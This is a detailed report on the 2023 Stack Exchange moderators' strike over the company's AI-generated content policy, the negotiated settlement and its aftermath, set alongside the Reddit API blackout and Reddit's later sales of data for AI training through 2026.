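Mithical, a moderator on the network's literature site, spent ten minutes typing up the complaints circulating in the moderators' private chat room. The write-up was meant only to help people agree on what they were angry about. The discussion then moved to Discord, a chat service outside the company's control. Wu and colleagues date the first coordination there to 1 June. The organisers reopened unused channels and reused open-letter software from 2019.

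The company then postponed its second planned action. Mithical cut it from the summary, leaving the AI policy as the main issue, and other moderators began suggesting changes to the wording. The summary grew into an open letter and a longer announcement on Meta Stack Exchange, the network's site for discussing its policies, both published on 5 June.

The signatories accused the company of imposing "a near-total prohibition on moderating AI-generated content". They objected that false answers and plagiarism would spread unchecked, that the private rules differed from the public ones in ways moderators were forbidden to explain, and that the company had overridden rules written by individual communities. They said they would strike until moderators could again enforce the bans on AI-generated answers.

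The announcement contained a longer list of demands, which LowEndBox reprinted. Moderators wanted the company to replace the AI policy and publish the private version. They also wanted public discussion before major changes, honest communication about the company's plans, collaboration in place of conflict, and an end to what they called dishonesty about the company's relationship with its community. It was much harder to judge when the company had become honest enough for people to return to work than to check whether it had replaced or published a policy.

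By August more than 1,600 people had signed the letter, including ordinary users and former employees. Its list of signatories marks about 125 of them as serving moderators, roughly 90 of whom signed on the first day.

### The work that stopped

Moderators stopped handling flags, the reports that users file about bad posts. Many users stopped filing flags, reviewing, voting and closing questions. Some also stopped asking and answering, though strikers disagreed about whether the strike covered this. A guide on the astronomy site told people to do nothing rather than cause damage, for example by upvoting spam. The guide marked several of the aims in its list as disputed, and a similar post on the chess site added complaints about layoffs and the design of the voting arrows.

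Charcoal, a volunteer group, switched off SmokeDetector, its program for finding spam across the network. This may have been the strike's most effective act, because it took only a few people and affected every site. In August, a user replying to Stack Exchange wrote that moderators on some sites could not have kept up with the spam without SmokeDetector, even if they had worked around the clock.

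According to the strikers, the number of flags waiting for a moderator on Stack Overflow rose from just over 130 before the private instruction to more than 3,000. That figure understates the backlog, because many of the people who normally filed the most flags had stopped. The effect was harder to see on other sites. On 3 July a commenter on another site's discussion page wrote that there had been no sign of the strike outside such pages, and wondered whether volunteer moderators were needed at all. Ordinary readers cannot see a flag queue, so they notice a strike only when enough spam or abuse gets through to the pages they read, which may take months on a quiet site.

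Before the strike, the company had already told moderators to reject most reports of AI-generated answers. Some had ignored that instruction, but those who had followed it were mainly withholding their other work, on spam, abuse and fraudulent voting, which the company still wanted done.

### Eleven percent or twenty-one

The company told the press that "a small number of moderators (11%)" had stopped some of their activities. The strikers replied that 113 of the network's 538 moderators (21 percent) had signed the letter, and that most moderators on Stack Overflow and most or all of those on Super User, Mathematics and Academia had stopped work.

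Eleven percent of 538 moderators is about 59 people. Since about 90 serving moderators signed on 5 June alone, the company must have counted very early or counted something other than signatures. It may have counted moderators who had stopped moderating, which would be fair if it allowed for those who were rarely active anyway. A network-wide percentage was a poor guide to the damage in any case, because it gave a moderator of a tiny site the same weight as a moderator of Stack Overflow, where the strike was strongest and the work heaviest.

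The strikers also objected to these statements because the company was again discussing moderators with journalists. In 2019 it had spoken to a reporter about a volunteer's conduct, and now it was suggesting that moderators had relied on faulty detectors.

The company also restricted what strikers could do on its own sites. It removed posts about the strike from the "featured" list that all users see, although a Server Fault moderator put one back, arguing that users should know why the site might not work as usual. The company also banned organising in the moderators' private rooms, except that moderators could post a single link to the election of their negotiators, with a note that the ban remained in force. Mithical quoted this exception in comments on an answer by kaya3 (2023), in *Timeline for Moderation Strike update*. One commenter objected that the line was hard to draw, because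 every moderator is also a user and users are supposed to discuss policy on the site.

### The missing data dump

The letter of 5 June did not mention the data dump, the free bulk copy of all public posts, because hardly anyone outside the company knew it had stopped. The next dump was due that day. By 7 June users were asking where it was, and on 9 June a former database administrator who goes by AMtwo answered that the company had disabled the upload in March.

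AMtwo personally switched off the dump's upload on 28 March 2023, and later published part of the conversation in which the chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, gave the order. The spring dump had already gone out, so nobody noticed one was missing until June. The decision came before the strike, so it could not have been the punishment that some strikers suspected. The timeline in Wu and colleagues has the chief executive pushing to shut down the dump on 7 June, but their text correctly places the decision in March.

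In that conversation, AMtwo warned that users would probably notice a missed upload and recommended explaining it first. Chandrasekar replied that they could make a plan with the community team "in the coming weeks". AMtwo lost their job in the May layoffs. Ten weeks after the order, users still had no explanation.

The decision deeply offended the network's contributors because the dump was their insurance against the company. Joel Spolsky, one of the founders, had once said on the company's podcast that if the site's owners ever ruined it, users could take the latest download and start a clean one. The dump was also used by Kiwix, which lets people read reference sites offline, and for an offline copy of Stack Overflow for prisoners and researchers in Antarctica. A former moderator told Wu and colleagues that many people accepted charging commercial users but objected to cutting off everyone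 else.

The company said it was protecting contributors from AI developers. Jody Bailey, its technology chief, said "we decided to stop the dump until we could put guardrails in place", DevClass reported. Chandrasekar had argued that AI companies should pay communities whose writing they use, so that hosts could reinvest the money, and Philippe told users that they were being denied attribution (both quoted in *The data dump diversion*, 2023). Many contributors also objected to the lack of attribution. One, interviewed by Wu and colleagues, complained that after 15 years of supplying data "we are not even mentioned".

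But stopping the dump was a poor way to get anyone credited or paid. As users pointed out at the time, developers could still collect the text from the public web pages, so stopping the dump would mainly hurt researchers and hobbyists. The licence on the posts also allows commercial reuse if the reuser gives credit and shares the result on the same terms.

On 13 June Philippe announced that the dump would return. He wrote that the company had never intended to stop it, only to pause it while finding out who used it. This seemed to contradict Bailey, and the company soon changed the sentence to say that it had never intended to stop the dump *permanently*. Users also asked how withholding a download could reveal who downloaded it. In March AMtwo had told Chandrasekar that the company did not know who its downloaders were, because the Internet Archive, which hosts the files, does not require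 people to log in. The last file finished uploading late on 16 June, eleven days after the strike began. The dump's return was the company's first concession to the strikers, on an issue that nobody had raised when the strike began.

### The company's case

In its statement of 7 June, Stack Exchange said its network might not survive. It cited the disputed figures on suspensions and departing answerers, and argued from experience that removing one person from a community, even briefly, reduces contributions disproportionately, because that person may not return and others may leave too. It said that deleting someone's posts for a reason they think unjust can do nearly as much harm. If even a modest share of the AI suspensions were wrong, the company argued, it would be driving away the people it most needed.

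The company also argued that staff must be able to justify a suspension when the user appeals, and that in many AI cases they could not. It did not accuse moderators of misconduct. It held that a host should not enforce a penalty it could not explain to the person who received it. That principle is reasonable whether or not the company's statistics were sound.

The company admitted it might be mistaken but asked, "How long can we afford to wait?" It saw no future for a network where moderators could judge whether a post was AI-generated, and perhaps none for one where they could not. It wanted a "middle path" between the two.

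This explains why the company acted quickly, but not why it gave moderators and the public different texts or why it did not consult people who read suspected AI answers every day. During the negotiations, it later emerged that the company's internal guidance was that staff should almost never contact moderators about their decisions. Moderators had not known this, and had been sending aggrieved users to the company to appeal, believing that staff would ask the moderators for their reasons.

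This hardly mattered for spam, because anyone who opened the post could see what was wrong with it. In an AI case, the evidence might be a comparison of ten answers or a function that did not exist, and only the moderator might have noticed it. The company therefore probably failed to verify some appeals because of its own rule. It is impossible to say how many, and asking the moderator would not have helped if the suspension was based on a hunch.

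### Three negotiators a side

The company asked for three negotiators on each side. The strikers elected Mithical and two Stack Overflow moderators, Cody Gray and Makyen. Philippe represented the company with two of his staff, Cesar M and JNat. They met on a private Discord server administered by Yaakov Ellis from the company and a moderator called ArtOfCode, so that neither side controlled it. Ellis had spent the first days of the strike explaining each side to the other, and both later thanked him for it.

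The talks lasted about six weeks, and publication of the private AI instruction took most of that time. The company had offered early on to publish it, but some moderators objected to releasing the text while it was still in force, because it would have shown people posting AI answers exactly what not to admit. Both sides hoped to have a replacement ready quickly, but it took longer than they had hoped. The text came out on 26 July.

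Shog9, a former employee who had signed the letter, thought this caution was a mistake. He argued that if the company had published the policy on the first day, users would have mocked it so mercilessly that it would have been gone by the third day.

The strikers made less progress in securing a remedy if the company broke its agreement with moderators, and at the beginning of July they reported none. Someone had suggested having a council of moderators handle this, but the council no longer functioned. The eventual solution, a vote of all moderators, came in the last month of talks, and a moderator proposed the numbers for it.

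Philippe accepted the agreement as "binding" on himself and the company, and pledged their best efforts to follow its letter and spirit. The strikers' representatives could not make a similar promise, because nobody had authority to order volunteers back to work. Several users asked Chandrasekar to endorse the agreement himself, because he had promoted generative AI on the company's blog that spring.

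### The agreement of 2 August

#### Judging whether a post is AI-generated

Moderators could now remove a post based on one strong heuristic or several weak ones, whereas before they had needed the author's admission. A strong heuristic is an almost certain sign of AI authorship that does not occur in human writing, while a weak one is often found in AI text but is little evidence by itself. Moderators were to warn users first and suspend only those who continued. This was milder than the policy Stack Overflow had had since December, which allowed suspension for a first offence.

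Moderators do not have to file evidence for each removal, but they must be able to name the heuristics if staff ask. This partly addressed the company's concern about appeals. Staff also changed their internal guidance so that they would contact the moderator in unclear cases.

The negotiators agreed on only a starter list of signs. A working group of moderators, staff and experienced volunteers would propose more and test their accuracy, and a community manager would approve each addition. The company also kept a list of signs it would not accept. Its research team was developing a test of how well moderators recognise AI text, using a method meant to be rigorous enough for the company to publish the results.

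All of these lists are secret. Surprisingly, the strikers asked for this themselves, though they had complained bitterly about a secret policy. Stack Exchange was willing to publish at least a sample, although Philippe advised against it, and moderators voted on Discord to keep everything private. They reasoned that people would learn from a public list how to disguise AI answers. One commenter thought some signs could safely be revealed, such as an answer that opens by saying it comes from a language model. Another replied that people would learn nothing new from signs that obvious.

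Hiding the signs used to enforce a rule is different from hiding the rule itself, and the network already keeps its methods for catching fraudulent voting private. But the secrecy prevents users whose answers are removed, as well as outside researchers, from checking whether the signs are reliable. Users have to trust that the working group tests the signs properly and that staff investigate complaints.

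Another user pointed out a practical reason for keeping the list out of the written policy. Patterns in language models' output change faster than the policy could be updated, because network-wide policies are part of the moderators' agreement and revising one can mean waiting through a review period and asking every moderator to accept it again.

Finally, the company agreed to show a warning to users who paste text into the answer box. Stack Overflow's moderators had found that many of the people they warned or suspended did not know about the ban. If so, some of the conflict between December and June had come from people unknowingly breaking the rule, and the warning would prevent more of that conflict than any detector.

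#### Making policy

The settlement introduced a review period of seven business days, after which the company must publicly post a binding network-wide policy. It also barred the company from ordering moderators to act against other users without a public policy. That rule was a response to the 29 May instruction, which had required moderators to decline users' reports without telling those users why.

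The agreement permits private instructions in two situations. The company may keep detailed criteria private if publishing them would help people evade a rule, as long as a public policy describes what kind of criteria exist. It may also give private guidance to an individual moderator whose conduct is under review, and that moderator is free to reveal it.

Changes to the moderators' agreement itself need at least 30 days for comment, followed by at least 60 days for moderators to accept the new text. For significant changes to the software, the company promised to ask users' opinions before releasing a test version, early enough for the answers to make a difference. It also stopped describing such changes as irrevocable. The "second shoe", which moderators had spent the days before the strike preparing to fight, had never been irreversible, and the employee who announced it had been mistaken.

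#### The data dump, the press and the chat room

The company publicly committed to keeping access free for the community to the data dump, the API and the Data Explorer, a web page where anyone can query the posts. In 2024, a separate dispute arose over whether it had kept this promise.

At least one member of the community team must now approve any comment to the press about moderation, and such comments must stay general and avoid specific cases. Nobody on the team had approved any press comments about moderation in June. Shog9 doubted the new rules would work, because in his experience employees in a hurry broke the existing ones.

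One clause covered moderators' behaviour in the private chat room, where staff had felt attacked. The elected room moderators agreed to do more about hostile messages, but moderators could still vent their frustrations there.

### Finding the company in breach

Until 2023, the agreement between moderators and the company included a procedure for judging alleged breaches by moderators but not by the company. The settlement outlined a procedure for the company's breaches, in which a vote by moderators can oblige it to reverse its actions and apologise. The company also promised to build the voting tool and not to obstruct on-site discussion of alleged breaches.

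The provisional thresholds were the same 20 percent turnout and 90 percent agreement that the final procedure requires. The network had 541 moderators that August, so the negotiators gave the minimum as 108 voters with 97 in favour. Both figures are rounded down:

- 20 percent of 541 is 108.2, so a strict reading requires 109 voters.
- 90 percent of 109 is 98.1, so at least 99 of them must agree.

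The strike gives a rough idea of how demanding this is. About 125 serving moderators signed the open letter. If all of them had voted that the company was in breach and nobody else had voted, the motion would have passed. But they signed over several weeks, during the network's worst dispute since 2019. When moderators voted on whether to end the strike, only 50 took part, less than half the turnout that a breach finding would need. The procedure is therefore usable only against conduct that angers moderators about as much as the events of June 2023 did, and only if most opponents of the motion don't vote.

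Shog9 called the clause "performative", though he was glad the company had agreed to negotiate it. He put more faith in the company remembering how much damage the strike had done.

### The votes of August

The organisers held separate polls in the days after the agreement, and the groups that had stopped work made their own decisions.

| Who voted | To end the strike | To continue |
|---|---|---|
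| Moderators, on Discord | 50 | 0 |
| Users, on Discord | 130 | 7 |
| SOBotics, a group that builds moderation bots | 15 | 1 |
| SOCVR, a group that reviews questions for closure | 50 | 3 |
| Charcoal, which runs SmokeDetector | Agreed to resume after discussion | No count published |

The organisers called off the strike on 7 August. The voting margins were overwhelming, but the 137 people in the users' poll were fewer than one in eleven of those who had signed the letter. Voters had to be on Discord or in the right chat room and still following events after two months. Anyone who had lost interest in Stack Exchange was unlikely to vote.

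Individuals could keep striking, and a few said they would. One user demanded that the company first apologise for its estimate that Stack Overflow received only 10 to 15 AI-generated answers a day, which implied that people reporting far more had been wrong for months. Philippe had apologised to moderators for a different matter, the wording of the private instruction's passage about bias against certain countries. They had read it as an accusation of racism, and he told them he had not meant it that way. The agreement did not require his apology.

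The work changed little for the moderators who returned. Journeyman Geek, a moderator on Super User, called the heuristics common sense in a comment to Stack Exchange and wrote that, apart from the length of suspensions, things were "pretty much back to as they were". The backlog took longer to clear. Makyen asked users to keep reporting AI answers but warned that it might be a long time before anyone dealt with them.

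### Whether the strike was about AI

Wu and colleagues argue that AI triggered the strike but that years of lost trust were the underlying cause. They read 2,070 messages from Meta Stack Exchange and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Their most direct evidence comes from a former moderator with 13 years on the network, who thought the same AI problem in 2015 would have caused some trouble but no strike. By 2023, in this account, people who had lived through the Cellio affair no longer expected the company to listen. Another interviewee said "we were just fed up with it".

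Interviews are good evidence of how strikers understood what they were doing. They also reveal things that public posts do not, such as how the community manager went silent and how moderators planned in private before appealing to everyone else. They are weaker evidence of causes. Wu and colleagues interviewed people between 14 and 22 months after the strike began, long enough for accounts of it to have settled. They wrote to 195 people and heard back from 24, and they recruited partly through the Discord server where moderators had organised. Everyone in the sample had spent at least five years on the site. UT Austin's *[Study concluded] Call for participants of the 2023 Stack Exchange strike* (2024), the researchers' public appeal for interviewees, also described the strike as related to the data dump, which may have attracted people who cared most about that issue.

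The messages were written at the time, but they too come mostly from people who felt strongly. The researchers chose 15 posts that had drawn at least ten votes, and moderators who kept working had little reason to write under them. About three-quarters of the network's moderators never signed the letter. Their views are largely missing, as are those of the executives who made the decisions.

One interviewee, who had used the site for five years, first learned about the Cellio affair from the strikers' publicity, followed links back to it, and decided to support the strike. The affair could not have been a long-standing reason for this user's distrust. Some of the messages of 2023 that refer to 2019 may also come from people who learned about the affair during the strike.

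The timing suggests that the strike required both distrust of the company and the AI policy. Distrust alone had led to resignations and an open letter in 2019, but no network-wide stoppage. In 2023 strikers went back once the company had replaced the policy, although hardly anyone claimed that trust had returned. One user said the agreement had solved the immediate problem and left signposts for avoiding the next. Distrust probably matters most in explaining why moderators did not wait for the company to reconsider. If they had trusted it, they would have complained angrily but perhaps given it a week or two to change the policy.

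Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping platform governmentality*, focus more on how a platform gets people to behave than on who was to blame. They borrow the term "governmentality" from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it for power that works by guiding how people conduct themselves, often without direct orders. On Stack Exchange, newcomers learn what a good answer looks like from points and privileges, and experienced users enforce those standards unpaid. People rarely think of this as the company's power. Renard and colleagues argue that the strike made that power visible, as moderators used the platform's own features to oppose the policy, mobilised users and bargained for more autonomy.

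Users changed their display names to say they were on strike, so that every comment they wrote publicized it. When Stack Exchange published the private instruction, some readers upvoted a comment thanking the company for disclosing it, to avoid seeming to upvote the policy itself.

On this reading, the settlement changed how the platform disciplines people as well as which posts it allows. Someone who pastes in an answer now sees a warning before posting it, and may get another before any suspension. Moderators regained the power to act on their own judgement, but they must choose from signs that a community manager has approved and be ready to explain their decisions to staff. One user who replied to Stack Exchange asked why moderators faced these conditions for AI-generated answers when the company trusted them to deal with spam, abuse and voting fraud without any.

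## The Reddit blackout of June 2023 and the sale of Reddit's data

A week after Stack Exchange's moderators went on strike, Reddit's moderators closed thousands of subreddits to the public. They were protesting Reddit's decision to charge for heavy use of its API, rather than AI-generated posts. The API is the interface through which outside programs read the site's data, and many moderators relied on those programs.

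Reddit's reasons for charging involved AI. When Reddit announced the charges on 18 April 2023, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told the New York Times that the company did not need to give the value of its data to some of the world's largest companies for free. Fortune (2023) reported that Reddit wanted to stop large technology companies from collecting users' posts to train chatbots. But the charges also applied to small developers whose apps people used to read and moderate Reddit.

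### What moderators stood to lose

Christian Selig, the developer of the popular app Apollo, said on 31 May that Reddit had quoted him $12,000 for 50 million requests. At that price, he would have owed about $20 million a year for his users' requests. Selig closed the app on 30 June, and the developers of Sync, BaconReader and RIF closed theirs too. Narwhal, Relay and Now for Reddit stayed open by charging users a subscription.

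Ordinary readers could switch to Reddit's own app, but it lacked many of the tools moderators found useful, as heise online's *Reaction to protests* explains. Huffman had said in April that developers of moderation tools would keep free access. This helped less than it might have, because moderators often worked in general-purpose apps such as Apollo. Jim Salter, who moderated a technical subreddit, told Ars Technica that he knew of nobody who used a separate app for moderating.

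Blind users faced a bigger problem, since some of them needed third-party apps to use Reddit at all. On 7 June the company exempted non-commercial apps designed for accessibility, and two, RedReader and Dystopia, later qualified. MostlyBlindGamer, a moderator of r/Blind, complained to The Verge that the developers would in effect have to maintain these apps for free. By 1 July r/Blind's moderators were saying they could no longer moderate from their phones.

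### Seven thousand private subreddits

Huffman took questions from users on 9 June, by which time more than 3,000 subreddits had promised to "go dark" for two days. He answered 14 questions but did not explain the price or mention the coming blackout, according to Engadget's *Reddit CEO Steve Huffman defends API changes in AMA*. Asked whether Reddit cared more about profit than it used to, he replied, "We'll continue to be profit-driven until profits arrive."

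On 12 June 2023, almost 7,000 subreddits went private, including r/funny, r/gaming and r/science. That count comes from *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), whose researchers were running an experiment on Reddit at the time. Reddit had more than 100,000 active subreddits at the end of that year, so less than 7% took part, but they included some of the largest. Several of them posted the message "Reddit is killing third-party applications (and itself)," which is quoted in Associated Press' *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023).

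Only approved members can read a private subreddit, so the blackout shut out people who had never heard of the dispute, including those who arrived from a search engine looking for advice about a phone or a video game. A Google executive, Prabhakar Raghavan, admitted to staff that users were "not quite happy" with search results after the blackout. Stack Exchange's strikers lacked the power to close a site and could only stop cleaning it up.

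Meyer (2023) reported that some moderators, including those of r/music, r/videos and r/iphone, had said from the start that they would keep their subreddits closed for longer than two days. Others reopened and protested in other ways. r/Art accepted only pictures of the comedian John Oliver. Several subreddits labelled themselves as adult content, which interfered with advertising without locking anyone out.

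### Reddit's defence of the charges

In an interview that Fortune (2023) carried on 17 June, Huffman said, "We can't subsidize other people's businesses." He denied that Reddit had banned outside apps and said it had only told them to cover their costs. A spokesperson, Tim Rathschmidt, said that hosting cost Reddit millions of dollars and that the company's prices were comparable to its own costs. In a draft filing for its stock-market listing, Reddit reported losses of $158.6 million in 2022 and $90.8 million in 2023.

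Those losses are a good reason to charge heavy users something, but they don't show that 24 cents per thousand requests was the right price, and Reddit published no breakdown that would let anyone check. It also gave Selig only 30 days between quoting the price and applying it, which was too short to rebuild a business around a subscription. Huffman told The Verge that the changes would also make data licensing a new source of revenue, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Reddit could not do that while leaving the API free for everyone, because AI developers would have had no reason to pay.

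Huffman's other argument was about the users the blackout had locked out. In an interview with NBC News, he compared moderators to landed gentry, who keep their positions because they got there first, and proposed letting users vote them out. He had a point, since most of the people who lost access in June had no say in choosing the moderators or in the decision to close. But Reddit did not hold elections when it replaced some moderators that summer.

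### How the company ended the protest

Reddit's staff urged moderators to reopen their subreddits and warned that they could replace those who refused. Many teams complied. When others labelled their subreddits as adult content, the company removed some of those moderators for breaking site rules. On 21 July it took over r/malefashionadvice, where people had been urging the community to move to other services. A company account called ModCodeofConduct became the only moderator of several subreddits and advertised for volunteers to run them.

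One of these was r/AccidentalRenaissance, which collects photographs that happen to look like Renaissance paintings. A moderator told Ars Technica that members of the old team had backgrounds in art history and an instinct for what belonged there, and that the pictures under their replacements were "Not Renaissance". Reddit could fill the positions quickly but could not easily replace that knowledge. Moderators of r/IAmA, which hosts question sessions with well-known people, kept their positions but stopped recruiting celebrities. This protest took little effort to continue, and Reddit could not stop it by threatening to replace them.

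Reddit kept its charges. Its concessions were exemptions for accessibility apps and moderation tools, and a promise to make its own app more accessible. Looking back at the protest in March 2024, the Columbia Journalism Review quoted "The short answer is no" as a verdict on the question "did we win?"

The Stack Exchange strike, by contrast, ended with written terms that the company had negotiated with the strikers' elected representatives. Reddit's moderators had no elected representatives, and Huffman said that the company was not negotiating over the charges. Reddit granted exemptions unilaterally and replaced moderators who held out. It could probably find new moderators for a general-interest subreddit more easily than Stack Exchange could find experts for Stack Overflow. Stack Exchange could also replace its AI instruction without losing revenue, whereas Reddit's moderators were asking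 the company to give up a source of income shortly before it sold shares to the public.

### What Reddit sold

Reddit told investors in the February 2024 draft filing that its posts were "a foundational part" of how developers had trained many leading LLMs. It planned to sell a live stream of public posts for uses such as tracking opinion about a product or trading on the news. It also planned to charge AI developers to train models on the archive.

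That month Reddit was also telling prospective investors about a contract worth about $60 million a year with a large AI company, as Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Is Said to Sign AI Content Licensing Deal Ahead of IPO* (2024) reported. Reuters soon identified the customer as Google, according to 404 Media. In the public version of the filing, Reddit then valued the contracts signed in January at a total of $203.0 million over two to three years. It expected at least $66.4 million of this in 2024, according to Sacra's *Reddit Becomes AI Training Data Provider*. If the reported $60 million is right, Google accounted for most of the 2024 amount.

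OpenAI signed a similar agreement later in 2024, but Reddit did not disclose the price. The press often gives a figure of about $70 million a year, which is an estimate based on a remark by Jen Wong, Reddit's chief operating officer. Slashdot's *AI Licensing Deals With Google and OpenAI* quotes her as saying that licensing made up a small part of revenue: "I'll call it 10%." Ten percent of Reddit's $1.3 billion revenue is $130 million, and subtracting Google's $60 million leaves $70 million. If Wong had rounded up from 9 percent, the same method would give $57 million. The estimate also attributes all the remaining licensing revenue to OpenAI, although Reddit's *Q4 24 Shareholder Letter* announced another licensing partnership, with the financial company Intercontinental Exchange.

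Reddit's quarterly results are a better guide to the total. They combine licensing with a few smaller items as "other revenue", so that figure is an upper limit on what the company earns from selling data. The 2025 figures come from Reddit (2025), and the 2026 figures from Rijo (2026), *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*.

| Quarter | Other revenue | Growth over a year | Share of all revenue |
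|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $36 million | 7% | 6.2% |
| April to June 2026 | $43 million | 24% | 5.3% |
| July to September 2026 | $48 million | 35% | 5.4% |

Reddit's data sales are growing again after a slow 2025, but advertising still brings in nearly 95 percent of its revenue. The company now makes the profits that Huffman was waiting for in 2023, with $283.3 million in the latest quarter. Licensing contributes to those profits because Reddit already stores the posts and spends little to sell another copy. The moderators who keep those posts readable get no share of the fees, though Reddit did let users buy shares when it went public.

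In the filing, Reddit also listed disruption from "actions or inactions by our volunteer moderators" among the things that might reduce its number of users, and mentioned the bad publicity of May and June 2023. Lasting damage is hard to find, though. Reddit had 73.1 million daily users in the last quarter of 2023, and thought some of the growth might have come from people whose apps had closed. By December, three-quarters of the users it had added since July were not logged in. Such visitors usually come from search engines, so Reddit was becoming more dependent on readers who lose access when a subreddit goes private.

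### Limits on closing subreddits and on moderating many

In 2024 Reddit began requiring moderators to get its approval before making a public subreddit private, a step they had been able to take on their own during the blackout. Reddit gave the blackout as one of its reasons, heise online reported. Moderators can still argue that a subreddit needs to close, perhaps because of a wave of abuse, but they can no longer close one in protest against Reddit without the company's permission.

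A prominent moderator, who spoke to Information Age under the name Paul, thought Reddit was mainly protecting its search traffic and advertising. He said that most of Reddit's visitors came from Google, and that making a subreddit private ruined its position in search results. This motive is plausible given how Reddit was growing, but it doesn't refute the company's case, because locking a page also harms readers who follow links to it.

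Reddit told moderators in September 2025 that its next rule would limit each person to moderating five subreddits with more than 100,000 visitors. The company said this would affect only 0.1 percent of active moderators, but moderators interviewed by Harding (2025) in *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again* disputed its account of the change. According to *Reddit makes major change to powerful mods amid r/Art drama*, some moderators could move into advisory roles from January 2026, and in March Reddit would begin reducing the powers of anyone still over the limit.

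Huffman explained the limit on how many large subreddits one person may moderate in a Reddit post in November 2025. He wrote that distinct communities need distinct leaders, which they cannot have if one person may run any number of enormous ones. He did not present the limit as a defence against protests, and users who dislike a moderator may well welcome it, but it probably makes protests harder to organise. When one person helps run twenty large subreddits, organisers can bring many subreddits into a protest by persuading a few people. Under the limit, they have to persuade more. Large subreddits may also lose some of their most experienced moderators, and the 0.1 percent figure is a poor measure of that loss because it counts people rather than the amount of work they do.

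### The end of free access

On 30 September 2026 Reddit announced that it would close the public API altogether. The timetable is in Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*:

1. Reddit stops accepting requests for new access on 31 October 2026.
2. From 12 January 2027 it starts cutting off apps whose developers have not registered or responded to it.
3. In March 2027 it closes public access for all remaining apps, except those of partners with written agreements.

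As recently as August, a Reddit administrator promised to "continue to support limited public API access". Moderators' bots must now move to Devvit, Reddit's developer platform, and the company is offering money to help with the move. Some moderation teams have years of their own code to convert. The free access that Huffman promised to makers of moderation tools in April 2023 will have lasted less than four years in its original form.

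Reddit also set 13 November as the end date for its RSS feeds, which let programs fetch a subreddit's newest posts without logging in. It blamed large-scale scraping, the automated copying of its pages. Moderators who used the feeds for alerts could switch to an app that sends them to Discord or Slack, but the company wrote that "there is no replacement" for other uses. Jeff Johnson, a software developer who runs a support subreddit, pointed out that Reddit already limited how often programs could read the feeds and asked why it did not tighten that limit instead. *Reddit to Remove RSS* (Tsai, 2026) collects this and other reactions, including moderators' worries about their work.

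Stricter limits would have disrupted moderators and readers less, but a determined scraper can spread its requests over many addresses. Reddit also has the same commercial reason as in 2023 to end all free access to its data. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reported that existing customers keep their access.

In October the company went further and said it would test requiring people to log in to see its pages. Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, reports that Reddit wants to improve advertising and keep AI companies from copying posts. Huffman also said the change would make Reddit better to use. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, found only two of these three reasons believable. The company is now testing this restriction, although Huffman criticised moderators in 2023 for locking users out of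 Reddit.

Losing those readers would now hurt Reddit less, because many of them are leaving anyway. Google increasingly uses AI to answer questions on its own search page, often without sending the reader to Reddit. Reddit has warned that its number of daily users, 130 million, could fall by more than a tenth in the last quarter of 2026. Its shares dropped 29 percent the next day, according to ykevinzhang (2026), in *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos*. People who log in and use the app already account for more than 80 percent of what Reddit earns from its audience.

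## Stack Overflow after the settlement, August 2023 to 2026

After August 2023, Stack Exchange, Inc. kept its promise to let moderators continue removing AI-generated answers, and Stack Overflow still bans them. The company was less reliable about consulting people before it acted. Within a year it had restricted the data dump, which it had promised to keep available. Over the same period, programmers almost stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow, so moderators had fewer and fewer new posts to moderate.

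### The AI policy and the working group

Stack Exchange called the settlement's rules for judging AI-generated posts an interim policy that would apply until the working group recommended a permanent one. No permanent version seems to have appeared on Meta Stack Exchange.

Staff were slow to test and approve new signs of AI authorship. In autumn 2023, a user replying to Stack Exchange's *Testing an AI-generated content policy banner on Stack Overflow* wrote that the company had assigned one employee to the job and that many signs were still waiting. The user had also heard that about 5,000 reports of AI-generated answers were pending, more than the 3,000 flags of all kinds that strikers had reported during the stoppage. Because the lists are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the group caught up.

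Stack Overflow's own ban did not depend on the group. In July 2026, Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) still forbade all use of generative AI in posts, including asking a chatbot to reword an answer the user had written. At least as written, the ban applied to the second-language writers who had used ChatGPT only to improve their English.

Other sites on the network got a weaker default. In January 2024 Stack Exchange was about to let each site choose between a notice banning AI-generated answers and one requiring people to cite them. A user, Joe W, then pointed out that the network's code of conduct already prohibited AI text without attribution. The company agreed, made the citation notice the default, and gave users a week to comment on a draft help page, which it published that February. A site can still ban AI text if its users reach a consensus. These rules are the closest thing the network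 has to a permanent policy, but they do not help moderators decide whether a model wrote a post.

### What the warning banner achieved

The settlement described a warning for people who paste text into the answer box. The company instead built a banner that reminds anyone who clicks in the box that Stack Overflow does not allow AI-generated answers. It tested the banner on half of a sample of users from 21 September to 28 November 2023.

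| | Without banner | With banner |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to a question that led to an answer | 0.97% | 0.98% |
| Questions answered | 57,953 | 58,040 |
| Posts flagged as AI-generated | 707 (1.22%) | 625 (1.08%) |
| Answers deleted | 16.49% | 16.42% |

The banner did not put people off answering. It cut AI flags by about 12 percent, or one fewer flagged post for every 700 answered questions. A difference that large would occur by chance in about one in 45 such tests if every answer were independent, but some users post several answers, so the evidence is slightly weaker than that. The company had planned to count only flags that moderators had confirmed. With thousands of flags awaiting review, it instead counted every flag that mentioned ChatGPT or LLMs, so the figures measure suspected AI use, not confirmed use. The deletion rates reveal little about the banner's effect, because 82 fewer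 AI answers would hardly change a total of more than 9,000 deletions.

Moderators had believed that many people posted AI answers because they did not know about the ban. But a banner directly above the text reminding users of the ban prevented only about one case in eight, which suggests that ignorance was not the main cause. Some users may not have understood the banner, however. One commenter noted that Germans abbreviate artificial intelligence as KI, and Spanish and Portuguese speakers as IA, and suggested naming ChatGPT instead. A staff member preferred to keep company names out. The banner went live on Stack Overflow on 10 January 2024.

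### The promised test and the unused vote

The company does not appear to have published any results from its test of how well moderators recognise AI text, although several employees had taken it by August 2023. Those results would have been the best available evidence on whether Stack Overflow's moderators had been suspending the right people, the question that started the strike.

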